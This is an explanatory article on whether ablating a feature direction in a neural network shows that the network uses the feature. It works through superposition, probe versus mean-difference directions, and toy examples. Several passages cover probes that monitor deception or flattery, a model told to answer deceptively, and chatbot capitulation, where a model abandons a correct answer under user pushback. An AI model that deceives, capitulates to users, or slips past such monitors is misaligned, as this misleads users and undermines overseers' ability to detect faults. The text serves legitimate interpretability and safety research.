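# Does damage from ablating a feature direction show that a neural network uses it?

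## What does ablating a feature direction do, and what is it taken to show?

Directional ablation is an experiment in interpretability research, which studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A researcher finds a direction in a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, that seems to represent some property, such as the sentiment of a sentence. The researcher then removes the activations' component along that direction and lets the network finish its computation. If the network does worse at a task, the researcher usually concludes that it was using the property. That conclusion can be wrong, because the same direction may also carry other information that the task needs.

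### Activations, and where feature directions come from

A neural network processes its input in layers. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a vector (an ordered list of numbers, often several thousand of them) called an activation for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains how layers share information in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each layer takes its input from a shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its output back in. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers so far have added, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Changing the residual stream at layer 10 thus changes the input of every later layer.

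Properties of a text often appear in the residual stream as directions. For example, activations for French sentences may lie further along a certain direction than activations for English ones. A feature direction is a vector d of length one (a unit vector) that a researcher takes to represent such a property. The distance an activation h extends along d is their dot product, d·h, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

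Researchers usually obtain d from labelled examples in one of two ways, both described in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). A difference-in-means direction is the average activation of the examples that have the property minus the average of those that lack it, scaled to length one. If the two averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), the difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and d is (0.6, 0.8). A linear probe is a classifier that converts the dot product of the activation and a vector of weights into a probability. Training adjusts the weights to make the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, and the weights, scaled to length one, give a direction. A property is decodable if a simple classifier of this sort does well on examples outside its training set.

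Difference in means is the cruder method, but Wu and colleagues found it among the best for detecting concepts in two Gemma-2 models, which helps to explain its popularity. Both methods use only activations and labels, so neither accounts for what the later layers do with the activation, which ablation is supposed to show.

### The edit

Directional ablation replaces each activation h by

h' = h − d(d·h)

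The dot product of h and d measures how far h extends along d. Multiplying d by that number gives the part of h along d, and subtracting this part from h leaves the rest.

For the direction d = (0.6, 0.8) from above and the activation h = (2, 1), the dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The part of h along d is therefore (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it leaves h' = (0.8, −0.6). Nothing is left along d, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. A second activation, (5, 5), has a dot product of 7 with d, so the part along d is (4.2, 5.6) and the remainder is again (0.8, −0.6). The two activations differed only in their position along d, so after the edit the later layers receive the same vector for both, and whatever that difference encoded is gone from this activation. The edit preserves differences at right angles to d. For example, the activation (5, 0) becomes (3.2, −2.4), which is still easy to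 tell from the other two.

Ablation deletes one number, d·h, which may vary with several things at once. The formula has no term for a specific concept such as French or sentiment.

Experimenters also choose where to make the edit. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) edited one layer at a time, so later layers could still add new content along d. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied capitulation, a chatbot's tendency to give up a correct answer once the user objects. They fitted a difference-in-means direction to cases where the model gave way and cases where it held firm, then deleted it at three points in every layer so that no layer could put it back.

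To measure the effect, the experimenter runs the same questions with and without the edit and compares the scores. If a model gets 80% right without the edit and 74% right with it, accuracy has dropped by six percentage points. When the direction stands for an unwanted behaviour, the score may instead be the rate of that behaviour, and a fall in the rate is used as evidence in the same way as a fall in accuracy. The edit can also affect more than the behaviour under study. Aamir and Bin Adil found that their edit altered the model's first answers, before any user had objected, so they compared only questions that the model had initially got right in both runs.

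### The standard inference

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) were early to state the reasoning explicitly, in *Amnesic Probing*. They argued that if a network uses a property for a task, removing the property should hurt the network's performance, and that if removal has little or no effect, the property is not an important part of how the network does the task.

"Amnesic Probing" (Elazar et al., 2021) addresses a weakness of probes, which can show that information is present in an activation but not that anything downstream depends on it. The experiments used BERT, a language model that predicts words from context, and removed many directions for each property, until a linear classifier could no longer detect it. Removing fine-grained parts of speech took 585 directions and cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 12.31%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it to 56.47%,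 so much of the damage came from losing that many dimensions, whatever they encoded. A probe could read the markers for where a phrase begins with 85% accuracy, yet removing them only changed word-prediction accuracy from 94.00% to 94.21%. Across the properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removal.

Later work has often drawn the same inference from removing only one direction. Jiang describes this as a default step in probing studies, where researchers take a large drop in performance to mean that the network depends on the direction and a drop near zero to mean that it doesn't.

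Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, averaged a model's activations over about fifty short passages for each of nine emotional categories, took the direction along which the nine averages spread out most, and deleted it at every layer and token position. Accuracy at sorting sentences into positive and negative fell from 87.96% to 82.45% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 84.40% to 68.58% in Qwen3-1.7B, and from 87.61% to 50.46%, about chance, in Qwen3-8B. Deleting random directions lowered accuracy by less than one point on average. Radwan concluded that the direction is "doing the work" rather than merely accompanying sentiment.

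However, those accuracies come from a separate classifier, not from the language models' own answers. Radwan trained the classifier on unedited activations and then used it to read sentiment from the edited ones. If the classifier relied on the deleted direction, it would fail whether or not the language model used that direction. Radwan's other results hint that the classifier and the language model may differ in this way. Steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations to change behaviour, had no measurable effect on the sentiment of generated text in the Qwen family, although the two Qwen models had the largest drops in accuracy. Radwan also makes the narrower claim that removing the feature degrades the readout, which the experiment supports much better.

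*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) draws a negative conclusion from ablation. It studies a network of 27 million parameters that solves Sudoku and maze puzzles by repeatedly refining two internal states. Linear probes on either state could tell whether a Sudoku cell broke a row, column or box rule with 87% to 88% accuracy, and whether a maze solution joined start to goal with over 92% accuracy. Deleting the probe directions did no more harm than deleting random ones, whereas zeroing one whole state at every step reduced Sudoku cell accuracy by 19.3 points. Rodrigues and Kang first describe the probe directions as "not causally privileged", which their data support as a comparison with random directions. Their conclusion makes the stronger claim that the directions "do not display any causal relevance", but a null result from deleting one dimension out of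 512 is weak evidence for that.

The same reasoning has a practical use in AI safety. Developers can attach a probe to a running model to flag, for example, flattery or deception, and may check the probe's direction by steering the model along it. But steering hard enough along a direction that is only correlated with the behaviour might also change the behaviour. Some practitioners therefore want to add ablation as a necessity check. They reason that if the behaviour persists after the direction is deleted, the model was not using that direction, and developers should not rely on it to monitor or control the behaviour. They are right that steering alone is weak evidence of use, but whether ablation supports their conclusion depends on what "necessity" means here.

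### Four claims in one result

Suppose a model solves arithmetic word problems in English and French. A researcher has a direction for the language of the problem, deletes it, and sees accuracy fall. The result could prompt any of these statements:

1. The feature is decodable. A linear probe can read the language of the problem off the activation.
2. The network is sensitive to this edit. Deleting the component along d lowers its accuracy.
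3. The network cannot do the task without the information. With every trace of the language gone, it fails.
4. The task computation depends on the feature's value. Change the network's record of the language from French to English, leave everything else as it was, and the working of the problem changes.

Decodability is the easiest of the four to establish, but the phrase markers in BERT show how little follows from it. An ablation experiment directly measures sensitivity to the edit. The other two statements need further evidence, which is easy to overlook because writers use the word "necessary" both for a piece of the network and for a piece of information.

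The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) teaches that ablation "suggests necessity on a distribution", while steering suggests sufficiency in a context. The distribution matters because performance might drop by a different amount on a different set of problems. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a study of attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens), counts a component as necessary for a behaviour when removing it reliably damages that behaviour. It adds that necessity in this sense leaves open what information the component carries and why the model needs it. This kind of necessity is only what the list above calls sensitivity to an edit.

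Jiang makes a similar distinction between a network that is fragile to losing one coordinate and a network that cannot solve the task once the information itself is unavailable. An activation can hold the same information in more than one place, so we cannot tell from fragility to one deletion whether the information was indispensable.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses "necessity" more strictly, for the counterfactual claim that the output on a particular input would have been different without the component. An average over many inputs doesn't show whether a given output changed. A six-point drop over a hundred questions could come from six new errors, or from ten new errors and four corrected ones.

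A model can also use a feature without needing it. The model in the example might use its record of the language to choose a way of parsing the problem, yet manage almost as well by another route when that record is removed. The drop would then be small even though the intact model had used the feature. Conversely, a large drop can wrongly suggest that the model used the feature if the deleted component held something besides the language.

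### Which of the deleted contents mattered

The two runs use the same weights and questions and differ only in the deletion. If there are enough questions to rule out chance, the deletion still caused the drop in score. The dispute is over which of the deleted contents mattered.

Damage from ablating a feature direction has two main possible explanations, causal use and co-occurrence. In causal use, later computation depends on the value of the named feature to produce the task output. In co-occurrence, the direction carries task-relevant content alongside the named feature, and the task need not depend on that feature. Co-occurrence should not be rare, because networks appear to pack more features into an activation than it has dimensions (superposition). Both can also contribute to the same damage.

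A van marked "newspapers" brings a village its newspapers and its baker's yeast every morning. If the van is cancelled, the baker has no yeast and can't make bread, but someone who knew only the van's label might conclude that the baker needs the news. Changing the headlines would not change the bread. If the baker did use the news, changing it could change the batch even when the van arrived on time. For example, the baker might read the weather forecast and bake fewer loaves when rain was expected.

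In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates an activation as a sum of many learned components, only a few of them active at a time. They ranked the components once by alignment with the probe direction and once by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top hundred in each ranking shared twelve components. Deleting components from this overlap flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting an equally large set that ranked high only for alignment flipped about 6%, and deleting random components flipped about 1%. Most of the components that align best with a probe direction may therefore have little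 to do with the effect of deleting that direction.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, erased an "overthinking" signal from a medical question-answering model and saw accuracy fall. Liu took the drop to rule out a "purely correlational" account and concluded that the signal is entangled with the task's computation. But that kind of entanglement requires only that the signal co-occur with medical content. Erasing the signal could lower accuracy by removing some of that content, even if the model never used a record of its own overthinking.

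## How can removing a direction hurt a task that does not use the feature it is named for?

In the simplest case, a later part of the network takes one number from the activation h by multiplying it with a vector of weights, r. That vector is the reader, and the number r·h is the reading. Ablation replaces h with h − d(d·h), so the reading becomes

r·h' = r·h − (r·d)(d·h)

Deleting d therefore changes the reading by −(r·d)(d·h).

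The factor d·h varies from input to input, and where it is zero there is nothing to delete. The factor r·d depends only on the weights and the chosen direction, so it is the same for every input. It is how much the reading changes when the activation moves one unit along d. If r·d is zero, the deletion leaves the reading unchanged, however much it removes from the activation. The formula gives the immediate effect on one reading, not the eventual fall in accuracy, because a real network has thousands of readers followed by nonlinear steps. Many models also rescale each activation to a standard length before reading it, so deleting one component slightly stretches the rest.

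Neither factor identifies the deleted content, because the formula contains only the total, d·h, to which several features can contribute. Researchers often model an activation as a sum of features, each multiplied by its own direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits a linear reading of such a sum into a signal from the intended feature, cross-talk from the other features, and a residual that no feature accounts for. Applying the same split, if the network writes the named feature along d, then d·h is that feature's value, plus every other feature's value times its overlap with d, plus any residual. The overlap of two unit vectors is their dot product, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

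### Two cases with the same drop

Suppose a question-answering network stores two values in a two-dimensional activation. The value t records evidence for the correct option, and f records whether the network's reasoning is going wrong. A researcher finds the direction for f and deletes it.

In case A (overlap), t lies along (1, 0), f lies along (0.6, 0.8), and the reader is (1, 0). On a question with t = 1 and f = 0, the activation is (1, 0) and the reading is 1. The failure direction d has a dot product of 0.6 with both the reader r and the activation h, so deleting it lowers the reading by 0.36, to 0.64. The activation had no failure content, so everything the edit removed came from t, which lies partly along the failure direction.

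In case B (use), t lies along (1, 0), f lies along (0, 1), and the reader is (0.64, 0.36). The network might work this way if a record of failing reasoning helped it discard a tempting wrong option. On a question with t = 1 and f = 1, the reading is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Since r·d is 0.36 and d·h is 1, deleting the failure direction again lowers the reading from 1 to 0.64, but this time all of the loss comes from f.

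A researcher who saw only those two drops could not tell the networks apart. Other inputs do separate them:

| Evidence t | Failure f | Case A reading, before → after | Case B reading, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 → 0.64 | 0.64 → 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.60 → 0.64 | 1.00 → 0.64 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 → 0.00 | 0.36 → 0.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

When t is present and f is absent, the ablation reduces the reading by 36% in case A and does not change it in case B, so inputs without the named feature make a useful test. When both are present in case A, the reading falls by 0.96, of which 0.60 came from f and 0.36 from t. An edit that removed only f would have left the reading at 1.

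The table also shows that f raises the reading in case A by 0.6, but whether the network uses f depends on how the next step uses the reading. Suppose the network answers "yes" only when the reading is above 0.8. In case A, it then answers yes whenever t = 1 and no whenever t = 0, regardless of f. Deleting the failure direction still turns every yes into a no. In case B, the same threshold gives a yes only when t and f are both 1, so the answer does depend on f.

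### The reader has to overlap too

If we keep the features of case A but change the reader from (1, 0) to (1, −0.75), the product r·d becomes 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The reading of the activation (1, 0) is 1. The deletion changes that activation to (0.64, −0.48), and the reading is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The two features overlap as much as in case A and the deletion removes as much of the activation, but the task loses nothing, and this reader also ignores f completely.

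A large overlap between a failure direction and a task direction therefore does not by itself predict damage. For this reason, Shi and colleagues distinguish the dot products between pairs of features from those between readers and features. The two sets are the same when each reader points along its own feature, as the reader (1, 0) does, but a network can learn readers that point in other directions.

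Such readers are more sensitive to noise. The vector (1, −0.75) has length 1.25, so it picks up 25% more random noise from the activation than (1, 0) does. If f seldom occurs and a threshold can absorb its interference, canceling that interference may help too little to justify the added noise. We can't tell from the formula alone which kind of reader a trained network has.

### Why features overlap

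In a space of n dimensions, at most n directions can all be at right angles to one another, so some features must overlap when a network represents more features than it has dimensions (superposition). In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Features that are rarely present seldom interfere with one another, and a nonlinear step can filter out small amounts of interference, as the threshold of 0.8 does in case A.

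Ablation can do a lot of harm in such arrangements. If the network reads a feature along that feature's own direction, and this direction has overlap c with the deleted one, the reading shrinks by a fraction c². In the pentagon, deleting one feature's direction would shrink the reading of each neighbouring feature by about 10% and that of each of the two farther features by about 65%. If two features point in opposite directions, deleting the direction of one removes the reading of the other entirely.

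Shi and colleagues describe two features that share a single dimension with opposite signs, so that h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is either 0 or 1. A readout that keeps only positive values of h recovers f₁, and one that keeps only negative values recovers f₂. Both fail only when the two features occur together. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the other, each readout captures about 95% of the variance in its feature. Deleting "the f₁ direction" sets h to zero, which also removes f₂, even on inputs where f₁ was absent.

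Large models also read more quantities from an activation than it has dimensions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which computes scores for more than 128,000 vocabulary items from an activation of 4,096 dimensions. The weight vectors that read out those scores therefore cannot all be at right angles to one another.

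However, crowding alone forces only small overlaps. By the Welch bound, a classical result that Shi and colleagues review, some pair among 128,000 unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions must overlap by at least about 0.015. The fraction of a feature's reading that is lost equals the square of the overlap, so an overlap of 0.015 removes roughly 0.02%. Many small losses can add up, but a single feature loses 36% of its reading, as in case A, only if the overlap is 0.6. An overlap that large must have another cause, such as a relation between the features or, as the next section explains, the way researchers fit the direction.

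Related features overlap substantially in language models. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) built 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B, each from ten pairs of antonyms. If the axes were at right angles, the three directions that capture the most variation among them would account for about 9% of it. They accounted for more than 45% in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one.

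They then steered a word along one axis and asked the model to place it on another scale. Pushing "piano" towards "beautiful", for example, made the model more likely to call a piano soft. Across pairs of axes, these side effects were larger where the axes overlapped more. Adding a multiple α of d to an activation changes a reading by α(r·d), so the effect of steering depends on r·d, as the effect of ablation does. The result suggests that the readers behind these judgements resemble (1, 0) more than (1, −0.75), since a reader that cancelled the overlap would show no side effect. But the model may also infer softness from beauty, in which case some of the side effects would come from using one feature to judge another. Side effects were weaker in the 70B model, but so was the effect on the intended scale.

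*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, where features share dimensions because they are related in the data. In its example, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" share one subspace, while "heads" and "tails" share another at right angles to it. Deleting the "rock" direction would disturb "paper" and "scissors" but not "heads" and "tails". Structural interference matters for ablation experiments because researchers usually choose a feature related to the task. A feature that signals that a medical answer is going wrong seems more likely than a feature for French to share dimensions with medical reasoning.

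### Measuring damage to other features

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, put a number on this kind of side effect. When an edit moves an activation from h to x, the activation's component along another feature's direction u changes by u·(x − h). They square that change and average it over all the features that the edit was not meant to touch:

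E[(u·(x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Here E means the average, and Σ is a matrix that summarises how the feature directions spread out through the space. The paper calls the result collateral damage and studies it for steering, but the definition also covers ablation. Substituting x − h = −d(d·h) gives (d·h)² times the average of (u·d)², which is the square of the readout formula with feature directions in place of readers. In case A, the damage to t is 0.36². This figure would be the same if the reader were (1, −0.75), even though the task would then lose nothing, so collateral damage measures disturbance to the stored features and only indirectly measures harm to a task.

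Nobody can list all of a large model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ from the model's activations on reference text. Their method, COAST, looks for the activation that causes the least collateral damage among those with the original length and a required alignment with the target direction. If movement in every direction were equally damaging, the best choice would be a plain rotation known as Slerp. When the required alignment is zero, that rotation gives the ablated activation, rescaled to its original length. Apart from the rescaling, ordinary ablation is therefore the least damaging way to remove a direction only if movement in every direction does equal damage. Related features that cluster together violate that assumption.

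On each of six benchmarks, Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation below −0.9 between collateral damage and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. This is weaker support than it looks, because they varied the strength of steering, and stronger steering would increase almost any measure of how far the activations had moved. Comparing COAST with Slerp better tests whether knowing where the features lie helps, and the differences between them were small and mixed. Averaged over steering strengths, accuracy was higher with COAST in Llama-3.2-3B (60.43% against 60.10%) and Gemma-2-9B (72.17% against 71.88%), lower in Llama-3.1-8B (65.70% against 65.95%), and almost equal in Qwen. COAST produced the intended behaviour more often in three of the four models, by at most about two percentage points.

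Even when features are represented separately, editing one can affect others. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and most of the components tracked no more than one of these concepts. They then steered with the component that most influenced each concept and used probes at the final layer to measure the effect on all the concepts. The average ratio of the intended effect to the total effect on unrelated concepts ranged from 0.25 to 0.62 across types of autoencoder, so the unrelated effects together tended to be larger than the intended one.

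When Mueller and colleagues steered with two components at once, the effects added up almost exactly, which they took as a sign that the components act on separate subspaces. The additivity does not establish that, because a linear reader would produce it for any two directions. Adding a·d₁ + b·d₂ to an activation changes the reading by a(r·d₁) + b(r·d₂), even if d₁ and d₂ nearly coincide. Their broader warning that separate subspaces do not ensure independent effects still holds, since in case B a single reader reads both features even though they are at right angles.

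### Using an axis and using a feature

One could object that this distinction is trivial, because if r·d is not zero, the later weights read the direction, so the network uses it and the researcher who ablated it was right.

The network in case A does use the axis, because anything that changes d·h changes the reading, whatever its source. But the researcher's claim was about a feature, "the reasoning is going wrong", and the network also places part of its evidence for the correct option on that axis. With the threshold at 0.8, switching f on or off would not change any answer, so the network does not use the feature. Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction when they grade claims about features. For a claim of causal use, they require that intervening on the feature change behaviour "through the claimed pathway". In case A, the ablation changes behaviour through t rather than f.

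A nonzero r·d also does not show that the connection is useful. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes connections between features that exist only because the features share too few dimensions. These interference weights affect what the network computes, but they do not improve its performance and may worsen it. When Olah and colleagues trained two toy networks from different random starting points, the useful connections appeared in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

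Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a trained one-layer transformer. The model's largest direct connection from the token "IN" to any next token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection can only make predictions worse. Large overlaps can thus be accidents of packing. Most connections in this model hardly mattered, since removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the prediction loss by only 0.01 nats. However, the connections with the greatest effect were overwhelmingly helpful. If deleting a direction does serious damage on ordinary text, it has probably cut some connection that the network needs. In case A that is the connection to t, so even good evidence of a useful connection would not show that the failure feature was involved.

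The two kinds of use are not always clearly distinct. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features are strongly correlated, a network can arrange them so that interference reinforces the signal. The 0.6 that f adds to the reading in case A could help in the same way if f tended to occur with t. If the threshold were 1.2 instead of 0.8, the network would output yes only when both were present, and it would then be using f, even though the directions and the reader were the same. Finding an overlap therefore does not rule out use.

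For some purposes, only the axis matters. An engineer deciding whether to delete a coordinate to save memory needs to know how much performance would drop, but doesn't need the right name for the coordinate.

The name matters to someone who wants to fix a failure by deleting its direction. In case A, the deletion would spoil correct answers to questions on which the reasoning had never gone wrong, while in case B it would leave those answers intact. Case A needs an edit that subtracts only f's own contribution, which requires an accurate estimate of f.

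It also matters for monitoring, because a monitor that measures d·h in case A receives f + 0.6t. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, it would go off on every question where the network had found the evidence for the correct option, whether or not anything was wrong. The vector (0, 1.25) would be a much better monitor because its dot product with the activation is exactly f. But deleting its direction, (0, 1), would not change the reading, because the reader (1, 0) is at right angles to it. A developer who trusted only directions whose deletion changed the model's answers would therefore reject this accurate monitor and keep the one that raises false alarms.

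## Why do directions fitted to failures pick up parts of the task?

In case A, the network stored the two features along overlapping directions. Even when a network stores two features at right angles, a researcher can delete both at once, because a direction estimated from examples may point partly along each.

If an activation is a sum of features, so is the difference between two groups' average activations. Each feature contributes in proportion to the gap between its averages in the two groups, so features with equal averages drop out. If a researcher compares French sentences with their English translations, topic should mostly drop out, because both groups cover the same topics.

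A failure-mode direction, such as Aamir and Bin Adil's capitulation direction, separates one kind of wrong output from other outputs. These groups are much harder to balance, because an answer usually fails when the network does some part of the task worse. Failed and correct answers therefore differ in how well the network did the task, as well as in any internal record of the failure. The difference in means includes both.

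### An example with separate features

As before, let t be the evidence for the correct option and f a record that the reasoning is going wrong. The network stores t along (1, 0) and f along (0, 1), so the two do not overlap. Correct answers have t = 2 and f = 0, and failed answers have t = 1 and f = 1. Subtracting the correct values from the failed ones gives (1, 1) − (2, 0) = (−1, 1), or about (−0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length one. The researcher calls this the failure direction, but moving along it lowers t as much as it raises f.

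| Edit | Correct state | Failed state |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Delete the fitted direction | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Set the component along it to its overall mean | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Delete f's own axis, (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |

Deleting the fitted direction turns the correct state into the failed state. The failed state does not change, because its dot product with the direction is already zero. If the network's answer depends only on t, and is correct when t is above 1.2, the deletion makes every correct answer wrong and fixes none of the failed ones. Deleting f's own axis would change no answers, because this network does not use f, but the damage from deleting the fitted direction makes it look as though the network used its record of failure.

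Setting the component instead to its mean over two equally large groups gives both states t = 1.5, so every answer is right. With a threshold of 1.7 rather than 1.2, every answer would be wrong.

The damage depends on how unbalanced the groups are. If the groups differ by a in their average t and by b in their average f, deleting the fitted direction removes a fraction a²/(a² + b²) of the reading of t from a state without f. In the example, both gaps are 1, so the fraction is one half. If the gap in t were 0.25, the fraction would be about 6%.

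### Probe weights and mean differences

Training a probe instead of subtracting averages changes the direction, but it does not reliably solve the problem. Training finds the weights that best separate the groups, and these can include a component unrelated to the property.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two channels of a brain recording. Channel 1 picks up the signal of interest, s, plus interference from the heartbeat, n. Channel 2 picks up only the heartbeat. The weights (1, −1) recover the signal exactly, since (s + n) − n = s. A researcher who took a large weight to mean that a channel contains the signal would wrongly conclude that channel 2 does.

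Haufe and colleagues call such weights a filter, as distinct from the activation pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. Here the pattern is (1, 0). When the signal is which of two groups an example belongs to, the pattern is the difference between the group means. The pattern also equals Σw, up to scale, where w is the filter and Σ is the data's covariance matrix, which records how each pair of channels varies together.

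A test of this distinction used 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which the signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and noise 30%. The weights of three versions of logistic regression correlated with the true pattern at 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76. Patterns computed from those weights correlated with it at between 0.96 and 0.99.

The choice between these directions changes what ablation removes. In the heartbeat example, the activation is (s + n, n). Deleting the weight direction leaves (n + s/2, n + s/2), so half of the signal stays in channel 1 and the other half moves into channel 2. Deleting the pattern direction leaves (0, n), which removes all of the signal but also removes the heartbeat from channel 1. Haufe and colleagues illustrate the two purposes with a surgeon, who must know where a brain function is before cutting, and an engineer building a brain-computer interface,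 who only needs to decode it accurately.

Recent experiments on language models mostly agree. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built a series of directions ranging from a probe-like direction, adjusted for how activations vary within each group, to the plain mean difference. They tested each direction in three models, both for detecting truthfulness and sentiment and for steering. They compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally, so that no direction would look better just because it was applied more strongly.

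Directions near the probe end were best at detection, ranking a random example with the property above one without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the mean difference. But for truthfulness, the best probing direction had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the mean difference, and some directions between the two steered better than either, though that advantage shrank or vanished when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property, the best steering direction was at least as close to the mean difference as the best probing direction was.

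So probe weights suit reading a property, while mean differences usually suit editing it. Sadeghi and Becker tested only steering, but the heartbeat example gives a reason to expect the same result for deletion. However, a direction can have a large effect without isolating the property. A mean difference may steer well partly because it changes everything that differs between the groups, including content the experimenter did not mean to change. Haufe and colleagues give the same warning about patterns, which also pick up any process correlated with the one under study.

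Probe weights can be closer to the named feature than a mean difference is, or much further from it. Suppose the states in the table are only group averages, and t and f vary independently around them. The Fisher discriminant, a standard linear classifier, divides each feature's gap by its variance within the groups. If t has a variance of 9 and f a variance of 1, the weights are proportional to (−1/9, 1), and deleting their direction removes only about 1% of the reading of t. If the variances are swapped, the researcher still gets a "failure" probe, but its weights are proportional to (−1, 1/9) and deleting their direction removes about 99% of the reading of t.

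Accuracy alone does not show which direction to delete. In the medical model, Liu found that probe weights and mean differences overlapped by only 0.23 to 0.54, yet the two sorted three kinds of error with almost the same accuracy (51.2% and 51.5%).

### Removing a concept that a classifier never used

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe for a concept may also pick up parts of the task, even when the concept is easy to read. They considered a classifier with a main task, such as predicting a person's profession, and a concept to be removed from its activations, such as gender, where the two labels are correlated in the data. The removal method trains a linear probe for the concept, deletes the direction of the probe's weights, and repeats. Elazar and colleagues used this method in amnesic probing.

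The proof assumes the easiest conditions for the probe. Main-task features and concept features occupy separate coordinates of the activation, and the concept features alone are enough to classify every example correctly. The probe is a max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. (Logistic regression approaches the same solution if training on separable data continues long enough.) Kumar and colleagues showed that the probe will still put weight on the main-task features if those features also predict the concept among the examples nearest to the boundary of a concept-only probe.

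For example, suppose each activation is a pair (m, p), where m is the main-task feature and p is the concept feature. Two examples with the concept are at (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and two without it are at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The sign of p gives the right label for all four, and a probe that uses only p has its nearest examples at a distance of 1 from the boundary. With weights of (0.71, 0.71), all four examples are about 1.41 from the boundary. The examples at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are farther away than before because m and p have the same sign there, while the other two are closer, at 1.41 instead of 3. This is the largest possible margin, so the max-margin probe weights m and p equally, even though using m doesn't improve its accuracy.

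Deleting that direction sends both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 0), so a classifier that reads only m can no longer tell them apart. The deletion also changes the first coordinate from m to (m − p)/2, so the classifier's output now depends on the concept too. Kumar and colleagues proved that later rounds of deletion cannot undo this mixing. Each round that removes something also shortens the activation, and enough rounds can remove all of its content.

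They then tested trained classifiers on four datasets:

- deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the concept
- detecting whether a tweet mentions another user, with the author's gender as the concept
- judging the sentiment of a tweet, with the author's race as the concept
- detecting number words in synthetic text, with sentence length as the concept

Kumar and colleagues used "clean" classifiers, each trained only on examples with one value of the concept, so that using the concept could not help it classify them. They kept each classifier fixed while removing the concept, and varied how often the two labels agreed in the probe's data, from 50% (no correlation) upwards.

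A classifier that doesn't use a concept should lose no accuracy when the concept is removed. But on the contradiction task, accuracy fell to the level of guessing except when the concept and task labels were uncorrelated. On the two Twitter tasks, it fell below 60% whenever the labels were correlated. On the synthetic task, it eventually fell to 50% even without correlation, but it fell faster when the correlation was higher. Researchers who applied amnesic probing to these classifiers would have wrongly concluded that the classifiers used the concept.

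Stopping the removal early did not avoid the problem. In synthetic data whose labels agreed 80% of the time, changing the concept in the input shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25% when accuracy began to fall. This shift was larger than before the removal started, as expected from the change from m to (m − p)/2.

These collapses came after many rounds, and deleting a single direction corresponds to only one, so they are weak evidence of how much damage one deletion will do. The synthetic results show that enough deletions can ruin a task without any correlation. But on the contradiction task, accuracy did not collapse in the uncorrelated condition, which suggests that correlation caused the collapse there. The experiments are good evidence against inferring use from damage, because accuracy fell even though the classifiers had been built not to use the concept.

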